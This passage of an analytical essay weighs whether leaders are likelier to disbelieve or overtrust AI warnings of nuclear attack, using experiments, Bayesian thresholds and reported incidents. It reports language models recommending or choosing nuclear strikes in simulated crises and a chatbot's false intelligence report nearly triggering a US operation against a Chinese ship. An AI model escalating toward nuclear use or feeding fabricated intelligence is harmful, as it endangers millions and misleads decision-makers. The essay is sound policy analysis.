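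The effect of extra detail also suggests that the soldiers had reasonable doubts about a recommendation they could not check, rather than a fixed dislike of machines. They were deciding whether to kill people, so doubting the AI was the cautious choice. Soldiers might treat the same system quite differently when it warns of an attack, because doubting it can then be reckless.

People may also behave differently in an experiment than in war. The paper discusses reports from Gaza that Israeli operators approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, operators who seemed to trust the system blindly may have been following low standards set by their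 commanders.

### A false warning in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao summarises an undergraduate thesis that put 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's. Each participant faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

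One group had no AI. Two groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Tao had manipulated it. The AI performed well in all four practice crises for one of these groups, but for the other it failed once, rating a plainly calm crisis as absurdly high risk. In the fifth crisis the indicators again looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

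| Group | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| AI that had always been reliable | 31.4% |
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

These percentages correspond to 11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44 people, 113 in all. The reliable AI accounted for about eight extra launches, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. This result is still the most direct evidence that people might launch a nuclear strike because of a false AI warning.

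Participants' decisions to launch depended on their threshold for striking as well as their trust in the AI. They tended to strike once they put the chance of a North Korean launch above roughly 61%, so anyone who simply accepted the AI's 67% estimate would have struck. That is a very low threshold for starting a nuclear war. A leader with the 95% threshold from the earlier example of launch under attack could believe the AI completely and still not launch. However, participants' own risk estimates also rose with the reliable AI, so it did change their beliefs.

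Tao acknowledges the study's limits. It had no group with a human adviser, and participants might have been just as swayed by a credible human analyst. In that case the problem would be trust in expert advice rather than in machines. About 68% of participants said they had no relevant expertise. Real leaders might be more careful or more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but they would also be under more stress and might have relied on the system for years instead of four practice rounds.

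The thesis also tested two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the same crises. Without an AI adviser, neither launched in the fifth crisis in any of ten runs. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are out of date, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using one AI to check another's alarm. If the second system is given the first one's verdict and tends to follow it, its agreement adds little evidence. Tao recommends running such systems separately and training them on different data.

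### What people learn from seeing an AI fail

Tao describes the single failure as an inoculation and suggests including simulated failures in operators' training. The idea is plausible and easy to implement, and it worked when the warning was false. But the AI in the experiment never correctly warned people of something they would otherwise have missed, so the experiment can't show whether the training improved their judgment or only made them ignore the AI.

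The results look more like the second. People who had seen the AI fail launched at almost exactly the same rate as people who had no AI, and the AI's warning did not significantly change their risk estimates. They seem to have given the warning almost no weight, although the AI had performed well in three of the four practice crises. If the attack had been real and the indicators had looked just as calm, they would presumably still have ignored the AI. The groups were small, though, so those who saw the AI fail might have kept some trust in it that the study could not detect.

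As with the American error over Iraq, one false alarm should reduce trust in its source, but rarely to nothing. Suppose calm indicators lead a leader to put the chance of an attack at 1%, and the leader used to think the AI was nine times as likely to raise an alarm before an attack as at other times. If a false alarm cuts that ratio to three, a new alarm should still raise the estimate to about 3%. That is far too low to justify a launch, but it is above the 2% at which waking the senior commanders was worthwhile in the earlier example. A leader who has learned to ignore the system stays at 1% and does not wake them.

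In Dietvorst's experiments, people who saw a model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it was better than the alternative. A training programme that shows officers only a system's failures might therefore replace overtrust with disbelief. If the organisation then tested those officers only on false alarms, it would count their disbelief as a success.

Researchers could easily test how the training affects responses to true warnings by repeating the fifth crisis with four versions of the AI's message: a true warning, a false warning, a true all-clear and a false all-clear. They would need to give the AI some information that the participants lack. In Tao's experiment, the AI's assessment supposedly rested on the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so they had little reason to defer to it when it disagreed with their own reading. Adding a human adviser with the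 same record as the AI would show whether people forgive a colleague's false alarm more easily than a computer's.

Trainees who see one failure in four practice crises may conclude that the AI fails a quarter of the time, whatever its real record. If every failure is a false alarm, they also learn nothing about false all-clears. A better programme would include crises in which the AI was right and the trainees' own reading was wrong. It would score trainees separately on how often they believed true warnings and how often they believed false ones. If both rates fell, the training would have made people more sceptical without making them better at telling true warnings from false ones.

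Letting trainees express partial trust could also be useful. Tao's participants could only choose whether to strike, but a real leader could also order another check of the sensors or raise the alert level. An experiment that included these options could show whether people who had seen a failure still took minor precautions.

### Senior officers and the pull of prior views

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied a group closer in seniority to a president's advisers than cadets or members of the public are. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes his October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, which shows people descriptions of a system with several features varied at random, to find out which features affect their trust.

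*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier article on AI-enhanced weapons, reports that service members questioned the merits of working with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was and how closely regulators oversaw it. Better performance and oversight could therefore change their minds, so they don't seem to reject algorithms altogether. But these officers were judging descriptions of systems. Someone who accepts an AI on paper may still reject its warning in a real crisis, and someone who rejects it on paper may believe the warning.

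*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a policy group. Analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and others worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber-attacks, and the third also had an AI that pointed out where bias might enter the decision.

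Groups tended to accept AI output that matched their expectations and set aside output that did not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. Few groups asked about the system's assumptions or how they would notice a mistake. Participants thought that people who lacked confidence in themselves might instead rely too much on the AI.

This looks like selective adherence, but the workshop provides only weak evidence for it. Pogrebna and Paul report participants' reflections rather than counts of how often groups accepted or rejected advice. Many comments were about what real leaders might do. The rounds always came in the same order, so practice could have changed how groups behaved. The organisers also did not compare how groups reacted to equally reliable messages that supported or contradicted their beliefs, so the pattern might not be a bias.

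Participants also disagreed about how a crisis would influence leaders. Some argued that leaders fear missing a real attack more than overreacting to a false one, which should make a warning easier to believe. Others worried about reassuring messages. One said that an AI that gave a low probability of conflict could tempt leaders into riskier strategies. A leader who already wanted to take the risk would have little reason to question that forecast, and might then dismiss the same system's warning when the strategy went wrong.

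## What a missed and a false nuclear warning cost

The harm from disbelieving a true nuclear warning depends on what the leader would have done after believing it. A leader who would have telephoned the adversary might lose a chance to clear up a mistake, while one who would have moved bombers might lose the bombers. Believing a false warning does little harm if the leader only makes a telephone call, but it could kill millions if the leader launches nuclear weapons.

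Leaders may have only minutes to decide how to respond. US satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, and the president could hear of an apparent attack a few minutes later, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). Early warning is still semi-automated, and Agahi thinks AI could improve how officers process, check and present the data (*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026). *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) warns that governments have begun adding AI to nuclear systems without the necessary safeguards.

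### The price of each step

A leader needs a separate action threshold for each possible step. The ratios in this table are invented. They compare the harm of not taking a step in a real attack with the harm of taking it when the warning is false.

| Step | If the warning is true and the leader ignores it | If the warning is false and the leader believes it | Ratio of harms | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
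| Telephoning the adversary | The leader loses a chance to stop an accidental or limited attack from growing | The leader is embarrassed and reveals something about the sensors | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| Moving the leadership | The attack may kill the people who can order a response | Government is disorganised for some hours, and the adversary may suspect a first strike | 49 to 1 | 2% |
| Raising the alert | Crews respond too slowly | Crews tire, accidents become likelier and the adversary may raise its own alert | 19 to 1 | 5% |
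| Dispersing bombers and submarines | The attack destroys them at their bases | The same costs, but more visibly and for longer | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Launch under attack | The attack destroys missiles in their silos | The leader starts a nuclear war | 1 to 19 | 95% |

The last ratio is plausible, even though a nuclear attack is about the worst thing that can happen to a country, because launching does not stop missiles already in flight. A country that fails to launch loses mainly the use of missiles that the attack will destroy, some of which might have hit enemy weapons still on the ground. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, which fits statistical distributions to the death tolls of past wars, concludes that deaths on the scale of a nuclear war pose a growing risk even though they become less probable. That is a good reason to set low thresholds for steps that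 would save lives.

Other steps fall between a precaution and a launch. In spring 2026 the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship by force because an analyst had used a language model to produce a false report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts the incident from CNN's reporting.

### One alarm in a crisis

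Imagine a crisis in which the base rate of attack is 1 in 20. The warning system has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it reports an attack. By Bayes' rule:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.05) ÷ (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 83%

The same system gave only 9% in the earlier example, where the base rate was 1 in 1,000. Both figures are guesses, and overconfident people tend to neglect base rates, according to *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*.

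An 83% chance of attack is far above the threshold for every precaution in the table, so a leader who took none of them would be making a serious mistake. It is still below the 95% needed for a launch.

The answer is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Probability of attack, given an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 2% | 71% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% |

Even with the worst system in this table, an alarm justifies all four precautions. An alarm would justify a launch at the 95% threshold only if the false-alarm rate were below about 0.26%, or one false alarm in 380 harmless occasions. The hit rate matters less. If the system caught only half of all attacks, an alarm would still mean a 72% chance of attack.

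Nobody can measure how often warning systems detect real nuclear attacks, because no system has ever faced one. Officers can count false alarms in peacetime, but the count depends on what qualifies as an alarm. From 1977 to 1983, American officers held 43 to 255 conferences a year about possible threats. They held two of the more serious threat assessment conferences a year in three of those years and none in the other four, according to data in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. No comparable recent figures are public, as Hayes (2026) points out in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, a study of a 2011 US manual on missile warning. The manual states that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

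A peacetime count might also be a poor guide to a crisis. Under the manual, an operator normally has to act twice to release a report warning of a missile attack on forces in a particular region, but the site commander can reduce this to once in a crisis. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* suggests that an attacker might also deliberately cause false alarms to make watch officers reluctant to declare a real emergency.

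An AI system would make the uncertainty worse at first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that developers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated attacks. The algorithms' hit rate would then measure only how well they recognise simulated attacks.

### Ten minutes for a second opinion

Knight-Boyle writes that US ground radars could pick up long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch. In the crisis example, an independent radar with the same error rates would raise the probability of attack from 83% to 99.8% if it also showed missiles. If it showed none when they should have been in view, the probability would fall to about 20%, which is too low to justify launching in response but high enough to justify every precaution.

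With a 95% threshold, a leader would not launch on one alarm but could launch on two independent ones. Barrett and colleagues use "launch on warning" for a launch after either satellites or radars report an attack, and "launch under attack" for a launch after both do. Waiting for both leaves less time to decide but screens out more false alarms. Marsh likewise found in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985) that accidental war was not very probable if the United States waited for that stronger evidence, but was significantly more likely under launch on warning.

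Real procedures may not require anything close to 95% confidence. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the option to launch under attack arises when sensors give "medium or high confidence" of a threat. Medium confidence would be far too low if a mistaken launch is 19 times as bad as a missed one.

### Why a second-strike force makes disbelief cheaper

A country with a secure second-strike force has little to lose by doubting even two alarms. Suppose a mistaken launch does 100 units of harm. If almost all of a country's retaliatory power is on submarines that the enemy cannot find, waiting for the attack to land might do only 0.1 units of harm through lost weapons, so its threshold for launching is a 99.9% probability that the attack is real. If another country keeps all its missiles in silos that an attack would destroy, waiting might do 25 units of harm, so its threshold is 80%.

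In the crisis example, the first country should hold fire even after the radar confirms the alarm, because a 99.8% probability of attack is below its threshold. The second should launch on the first alarm, at 83%, even if its leader trusts the system no more than the first country's leader does. If the false-alarm rate is actually 2%, the probability is 71% and the second country should wait too. Whether it starts a nuclear war could depend on a difference in error rates too small for anyone to detect.

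The secure country's leader can wait until nuclear weapons explode, which removes most of the doubt about the warning. Knight-Boyle lists waiting among a US president's options. The United States has satellites that detect nuclear detonations.

Horowitz expects countries that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. He also suggests that slightly too much distrust of a good algorithm could be a useful hedge when the algorithm reports a missile attack. That is reasonable for the decision to launch, but the same distrust would only make missing a real attack more likely if it were applied to precautions.

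AI could also weaken second-strike forces. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that systems able to find submarines and mobile missile launchers would make countries less confident that they could retaliate, and so more inclined to strike first. Horowitz doubts this will be easy. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. If Shanahan's fear comes true, the consequences of disbelieving a true warning will become worse for everyone.

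### What submarines cannot protect

An attack might kill the president, who alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and leave nobody to order surviving submarines to fire. Moving the president and having back-up commanders address this danger directly, so launching on warning is a poor remedy for it. The United States always keeps an airborne command post ready to take off within minutes, and another type of aircraft can pass on launch orders and fire land-based missiles. US command systems have to keep working during and after an attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The argument for launching on warning is stronger for countries without such back-ups, and against missiles fired from a submarine close to shore, which Barrett and colleagues think could leave effectively no time to decide.

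The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert*, which defends land-based missiles, denies that the United States relies on launching at the first warning. It argues that missiles that can launch within minutes are still valuable because adversaries know they face a quick response. This is a good reason to keep the ability to launch quickly but a weaker reason to use it, because by the time missiles appear on the screen, either deterrence has failed or the alarm is false. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) questions how much strategic value silo-based missiles will keep. If they become less valuable, a country loses less by waiting.

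The best objection concerns civilians, because a second-strike force does not shelter them. If telling people to take cover would save 100,000 lives in a real attack and cause 10 accidental deaths in a false alarm, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real attack is above 0.01%. Even the 9% probability in the peacetime alarm is well above that threshold. If a government repeated the order many times, people who had taken cover for nothing might ignore the next warning. Still, many people could die if a leader who rightly refuses to launch also refuses to warn the public.

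Missile defence also favours believing warnings early, because interceptors have little time to work. According to the manual Hayes studied, US commanders already prefer fast reports to certain ones for attacks on their forces abroad, and accept more false reports as a result. For an attack on the United States itself, the manual requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes worries that both kinds of report depend on many of the same sensors, so a regional error could quickly affect decisions in Washington. Firing interceptors is also risky, because an adversary might mistake them on radar for an attack, much as Russia misread a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

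### Acting days ahead

Tactical warning leaves a leader with few choices. Bombers can take off in minutes, but submarines in port may need days to get to sea, and a government cannot quickly move thousands of officials. Strategic warning allows time for all of these steps, and most of them can be reversed. Disbelief may therefore do the most harm several days before an attack, when radar has not yet detected anything. A leader who has already sent the submarines to sea also risks less by doubting a later alarm.

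Copple proposes that US military planners stop waiting for unambiguous warning and prepare to act on ambiguous warning, meaning signs of an adversary's posture and its readiness to start a war. Intelligence agencies usually express such warning with moderate or even low confidence. The proposal covers military plans in general. It suits nuclear precautions well because the threshold for taking them is low, but it would be disastrous as a rule for launching. Hayes also thinks it is often misleading, "if not delusional", to assume that warning will be unambiguous. If he is right, a leader who requires unambiguous warning before launching may never get it, and should plan for that.

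The main objection to acting early is that precautions can alarm the adversary. Stalin feared this in 1941, and the danger is greater when both sides have nuclear weapons and might gain by firing first. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm to a country with its bombers and submarines at their bases, but 80 if it had dispersed them. Suppose also that dispersal has almost no downside except the risk of provoking an attack that would not otherwise come. If that risk is 1%, dispersal is worthwhile when the probability of attack without it is above about 4%. If the risk is 10%, the threshold rises to about 29%.

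In a crisis where the chance of an attack is 1 in 20, dispersing the submarines before any alarm is worthwhile only if the chance of provocation is below about 1.3%. After the alarm, when the chance of an attack is 83%, dispersal is worthwhile whatever the chance of provocation, but the submarines may no longer have time to leave. The risk of provocation is a strong enough objection to rule out some early precautions. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that dispersal would deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed.

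How a country takes a precaution can matter as much as whether it does. Dispersing submarines away from an adversary's coast gives the adversary more time to check an alarm, and dispersing them towards it would have the opposite effect. Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. Their median estimate fell from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries kept their submarines far from each other's shores, and to 0.5% if only one did. The direction makes sense, but the figures are rough, since the 90% range for the 0.9% estimate ran from 0.02% to 7%.

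Raising the alert can make a mistaken launch more likely. Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis, both countries would become willing to launch on evidence from one type of sensor instead of two. If so, the alert would lower the standard of evidence just when each side was most likely to misread the other. A leader could avoid this by putting crews on alert without changing the rules for launching.

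A government can make its other precautions less provocative by telephoning the adversary to explain them as they happen. What the adversary says on the call is poor evidence of its intentions, because a government planning an attack would deny it, just as Egypt announced before its 1973 attack that it was sending reservists home. The call helps most when neither side wants a war and each has seen the other preparing for one.

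## Whether leaders are likelier to disbelieve AI than to overtrust it

Most people who write about AI and nuclear weapons worry that leaders will believe a machine too readily. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin used an AI chatbot to search for work published since 2022. Leaving out articles by or about the US military, he found that views on putting AI in nuclear weapons systems were mostly negative, largely because of fears of accidental escalation. This method is rough, but Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, also calls the hopeful view a minority one in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview.

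The argument that disbelief is the larger danger has four premises:

1. Leaders have often rejected true warnings.
2. They will reject a machine's true warning at least as readily as a person's.
3. In a nuclear crisis the leader decides, not the operator at the screen.
4. Missing a real nuclear attack is at least as bad as believing a false warning of one.

### What AI does in nuclear warning so far

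As far as is publicly known, no leader yet receives warnings of nuclear attack directly from an AI. Agahi wrote in November 2026 that human operators still interpret the data from American early-warning systems. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear work with AI continued, such as protecting command systems from cyberattack.

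Other projects would give AI a more direct role in missile warning. Agahi writes that in 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that combines satellite, radar and other data and finds connections that analysts might miss. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) writes that the Pentagon wants AI that can reduce the confusion of missile defence.

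In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to nuclear command and control. This claim is hard to reconcile with Scharre and Depp's account, at least for the United States, and Kimball names no nuclear system that already uses AI. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the defence analyst Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But a secret nuclear project is unlikely to appear in a published request.

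Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a nuclear system. Conventional and nuclear forces share some sensors, so Horowitz thinks AI will inevitably reach nuclear early warning even if governments try to keep it out of purely nuclear equipment.

### Leaders' record of rejecting warnings

Stalin, Israel's leaders and several European governments all discounted warnings that proved correct. These cases show that leaders can discount a true warning even when they have good evidence for it, but they don't show how often this happens.

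Some of the reasons for disbelief in those cases also apply to a machine more than others. Stalin asked who would gain if he believed a warning. That question doesn't apply to a country's own radar, which has no interests, though a leader might still suspect that an enemy had hacked it. Distrust because of past mistakes, as after Iraq, applies more closely, since an AI system will have made mistakes too. A fixed theory about the enemy, like Israel's Concept in 1973, would make leaders less likely to believe a warning from any source.

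Most of those leaders also had days or weeks to explain the evidence away, while a president might have minutes. Haste could make a leader fall back on what he already believed or accept whatever the screen showed, and we can't tell from the historical cases which is more likely.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses Cold War history to argue against trusting AI. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet positions in Cuba, but he chose a naval quarantine and secret diplomacy. The article suggests that an AI trained on the doctrine of the time might have chosen war. This is a good argument against letting a machine decide, but it offers little evidence about whether people would believe one. If anything, Kennedy's decision shows that a leader can resist a confident recommendation even when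 nearly everyone around him supports it.

Another of the article's examples is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that Soviet leaders feared might be cover for a real attack. They readied nuclear weapons, but the American general Leonard Perroots recommended not responding in kind. The article credits him with realising what was happening, but *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes a declassified US report that called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". If the report is right, American officers failed to see how serious a real Soviet alert was, and this may have prevented a war, so believing a true warning does not guarantee a safer response.

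### Whether a machine is easier to reject than a person

Singer thinks political leaders have too much confidence in themselves to ever "blindly follow [AI's] advice contrary to their own judgment". He expects authoritarian leaders to be even less willing to hand over decisions to AI. He also cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Horowitz similarly thinks senior officials may ignore an algorithm because they rose through their own expertise. But he thinks they could just as easily become infatuated with new technology, depending on the person and the situation.

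Singer's claim is mainly about advice on whether to launch. A leader who would never let a machine make that decision might still believe its report of missiles in flight. Singer also assumes that the leader already has a judgment for the AI to contradict. Yet he notes that under time pressure, leaders tend to stick to the first ideas they hear. If a president hears an AI's alarm first, that alarm may become the starting point for the president's own judgment.

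In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how trust in a new technology can change in three stages:

- **Automation bias:** people expect more from the technology than it can do.
- **Trust gap:** accidents and disappointments reduce trust while the technology keeps improving, until it works better than people think.
- **Calibration:** with experience, trust comes to match how well the technology works.

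One of his examples of a trust gap is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Another is a survey of soldiers who call in air support, which found that they preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when both had identical capabilities.

In this model, leaders are likelier to disbelieve AI than to overtrust it only during the trust gap. Horowitz thinks the automation-bias stage, when leaders would believe AI too readily, is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. A trust gap can also keep an army from adopting a system at all, as with the rifles, in which case there would be no warning to disbelieve. Horowitz calls the model notional and points out that some products, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a cycle of hype and disappointment. People in the same chain of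 command could also be at different stages. An officer who uses the system every day might know how far to trust it, while a president who has seen it in one briefing might trust it far too much or too little.

If Horowitz is right that a small trust gap could be a useful hedge in missile-attack detection, some disbelief is worth accepting to reduce mistaken launches. But distrust helps prevent them only when the AI reports an attack, not when it reports no attack.

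The experiments don't settle whether people reject machines more readily than they reject other people. Israeli military personnel seemed to do so, West Point cadets did not, and civilians' trust often depended on whether they had seen the machine fail. The premise that leaders will reject a machine at least as readily as a person is therefore plausible for a system with a poor reputation, but nobody has shown that it holds in general.

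Scharre, who has worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, worries more about a system with a good reputation. In a January 2025 debate described in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, he argued that an early-warning AI could perform well in peacetime and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. By then its users might have stopped thinking for themselves.

A good peacetime record would mean the system had raised few false alarms, which is a reason to take an alarm seriously as long as the crisis hasn't changed how the system behaves. But the record is no evidence that the system would detect a real attack, because a system that could never raise an alarm would also have a perfect peacetime record. Leaders who overtrust a system because of its record could therefore miss a real attack as well as launch needlessly.

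### What reaches the leader

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from operators. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) describe how US Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, although people were involved in both decisions. They also argue that nobody can watch a machine work for hours and then suddenly take over when it fails. Leaders may not behave like operators, because a president or party leader doesn't spend hours monitoring a machine and can ask advisers to explain a warning before acting on it.

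But the leader depends on what operators and officers report. In Sankaran's account of the American system, NORAD assesses the satellite and radar data in light of the political situation and passes its conclusion up the chain of command. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, thought this left the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

If AI were used early in that chain, the president would hear a general report that satellites and radars had confirmed an attack, without seeing any AI output to distrust. Shanahan, a retired US general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, warns that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are told. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

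The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 shows how this can happen. It circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and immediately caused alarm, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were planning to board the ship, when an analyst found that AI had generated the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials called off the operation after establishing that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

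Commanders who didn't know the report came from AI could not discount it for that reason. Biddle stresses that the model was under direct human supervision, so human involvement did not keep the error out. The account rests on anonymous sources and concerns conventional intelligence, not missile warning, and someone caught the mistake in time. Even so, it is the clearest known example of an AI error reaching commanders as ordinary intelligence.

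The wording of the system's findings could also matter. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that detects a missile being fuelled. If the display shows "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion. After several officers have passed the message on, the leader may hear only the conclusion.

Since 2022, US policy has required human involvement in all actions "critical to informing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre point out that the policy doesn't define those actions. They ask whether an officer could deliver an algorithm's recommendation to the president, or would first have to study the data and form a judgment. If officers only deliver the recommendation, leaders could act on AI advice without trusting AI.

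This objection greatly weakens the case that leaders will disbelieve a warning because it comes from AI, but a leader could still reject the warning. Stalin rejected reports from his own spies, and a president might reject a report from his own generals. AI early in the warning chain could also cause a missed attack even if no one disbelieves a warning. Software that removes false missile tracks could remove a real one, and the leader would then get no warning.

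### How bad each error is, and how often it could happen

The premise that ignoring a true warning is at least as bad as acting on a false one holds for precautions, such as moving the leadership or telling the public to take cover. It doesn't hold for launching nuclear weapons, at least for a country that could still retaliate after an attack. Writers who worry that leaders will overtrust AI are usually thinking of a launch. They can be right about launches, and disbelief can still be the larger danger for precautions.

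Even if all four premises were true, they would not prove that disbelief is the larger danger. They leave out how often leaders will receive true and false warnings:

harm from disbelief = true warnings × share wrongly rejected × C(miss)

harm from overtrust = false warnings × share wrongly acted on × C(false alarm)

Suppose leaders reject half of all true warnings and act on 5% of false ones. The table uses the same invented cost ratios as the earlier examples.

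| Decision | Relative cost of the errors | Disbelief does more harm if there is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersing bombers and submarines | A miss is 9 times as bad | 1 true warning for every 90 false ones |
| A step with equal costs | The errors are equally bad | 1 true warning for every 10 false ones |
| Launching nuclear weapons | A false alarm is 19 times as bad | 19 true warnings for every 10 false ones |

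Every publicly known warning of nuclear attack has been false. Disbelief is therefore the larger danger in launch decisions only if future warnings are very different from past ones, or if leaders almost never act on false warnings. It is much easier to argue that disbelief is the larger danger in decisions about precautions. Better AI could make overtrust less of a danger by reducing how many false warnings reach leaders.

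### Warnings that fit a leader's fears

Leaders may believe warnings that fit what they already fear, rather than having a general tendency to disbelieve or overtrust AI. Israeli military intelligence dismissed signs of war in 1973 but suspected a trick when Sadat came to make peace in 1977.

Kimball writes that leaders under stress are vulnerable to automation bias. But the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, under extreme stress, disregarded correct computer data that didn't fit the attack they expected. Stress may strengthen people's expectations more than their trust in machines.

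Two leaders can also react very differently to the same alarm without either being biased. Suppose both correctly think that the alarm is 20 times as likely during a real attack as at other times. If one thought beforehand that the chance of attack was 1% and the other thought it was 40%, the alarm should raise their estimates to about 17% and 93%. Observers may then say that the first leader distrusted the AI if the attack is real, or that the second trusted it too much if the alarm is false, even though both trusted it equally and differed only in their earlier estimates.

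Singer reports that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. He mentions American and Pakistani leaders who reacted to AI-generated images online or spread them. This is consistent with his view that leaders won't defer to AI, because a person fooled by a fake image doesn't know that a machine made it. But it shows that a leader who distrusts AI can still act on its output.

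### When the AI reports no attack

AI might also give a leader evidence that an alarm is false. Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would search for evidence that no attack is happening and show it to decision-makers while they fear one. He hopes it would do by design what Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he judged a warning of a US missile attack to be false.

This kind of system reverses the effects of trust and distrust, so leaders who distrust it risk needless launches, while leaders who overtrust it risk misses. Horowitz recognises part of this when he writes that AI could give leaders more time to detect false warnings, and that a trust gap would make them less likely to do so.

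Suppose satellites report an attack in a crisis and the leader puts the chance that it is real at 83%. The AI correctly identifies 90% of false alarms but wrongly calls 10% of real attacks false. If it calls this alarm false, the leader's estimate should fall to about 35%. A leader who ignores the AI stays at 83%. In the earlier example of a country with all its missiles in vulnerable silos and a launch threshold of 80%, the leader would launch at 83% but hold fire at 35%. A leader who trusts the AI completely makes the opposite mistake and takes no precautions, although a 35% chance of attack is more than enough to justify them.

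Sankaran suggests training the algorithm on past false alerts, which could help it recognise faulty chips and reflected sunlight. But an algorithm trained only on false alerts could get a perfect score by calling every alarm false, and its verdict would be worthless. Its designers would have to add simulated attacks. Horowitz thinks this risk is manageable for something as specific as a missile launch, and notes that human officers also have to train on simulated attacks.

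In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) warns that a system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. Language models also might not favor restraint by default. Singer describes a King's College London study in which they resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises.

A leader may find an all-clear easier to believe than an alarm because it lets him avoid a terrible decision. But a leader already convinced that the enemy is about to strike might dismiss the all-clear as naive or suspect the enemy of tampering with the system. His reaction probably depends more on his fears than on his opinion of AI.

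In the debate with Scharre, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that AI could analyse missile data faster and leave leaders more time to think. A leader who distrusts the analysis and makes people repeat it loses the time the AI saved, even if the verdict stays the same.

A government could limit both dangers with a rule that an AI's assessment that a warning is false can delay a launch but not cancel precautions. Even a leader who wrongly trusted an all-clear would then have moved the bombers and warned the public. The rule would suit a country with submarines at sea much better than one with all its missiles in silos, because the second country could lose its missiles by waiting.
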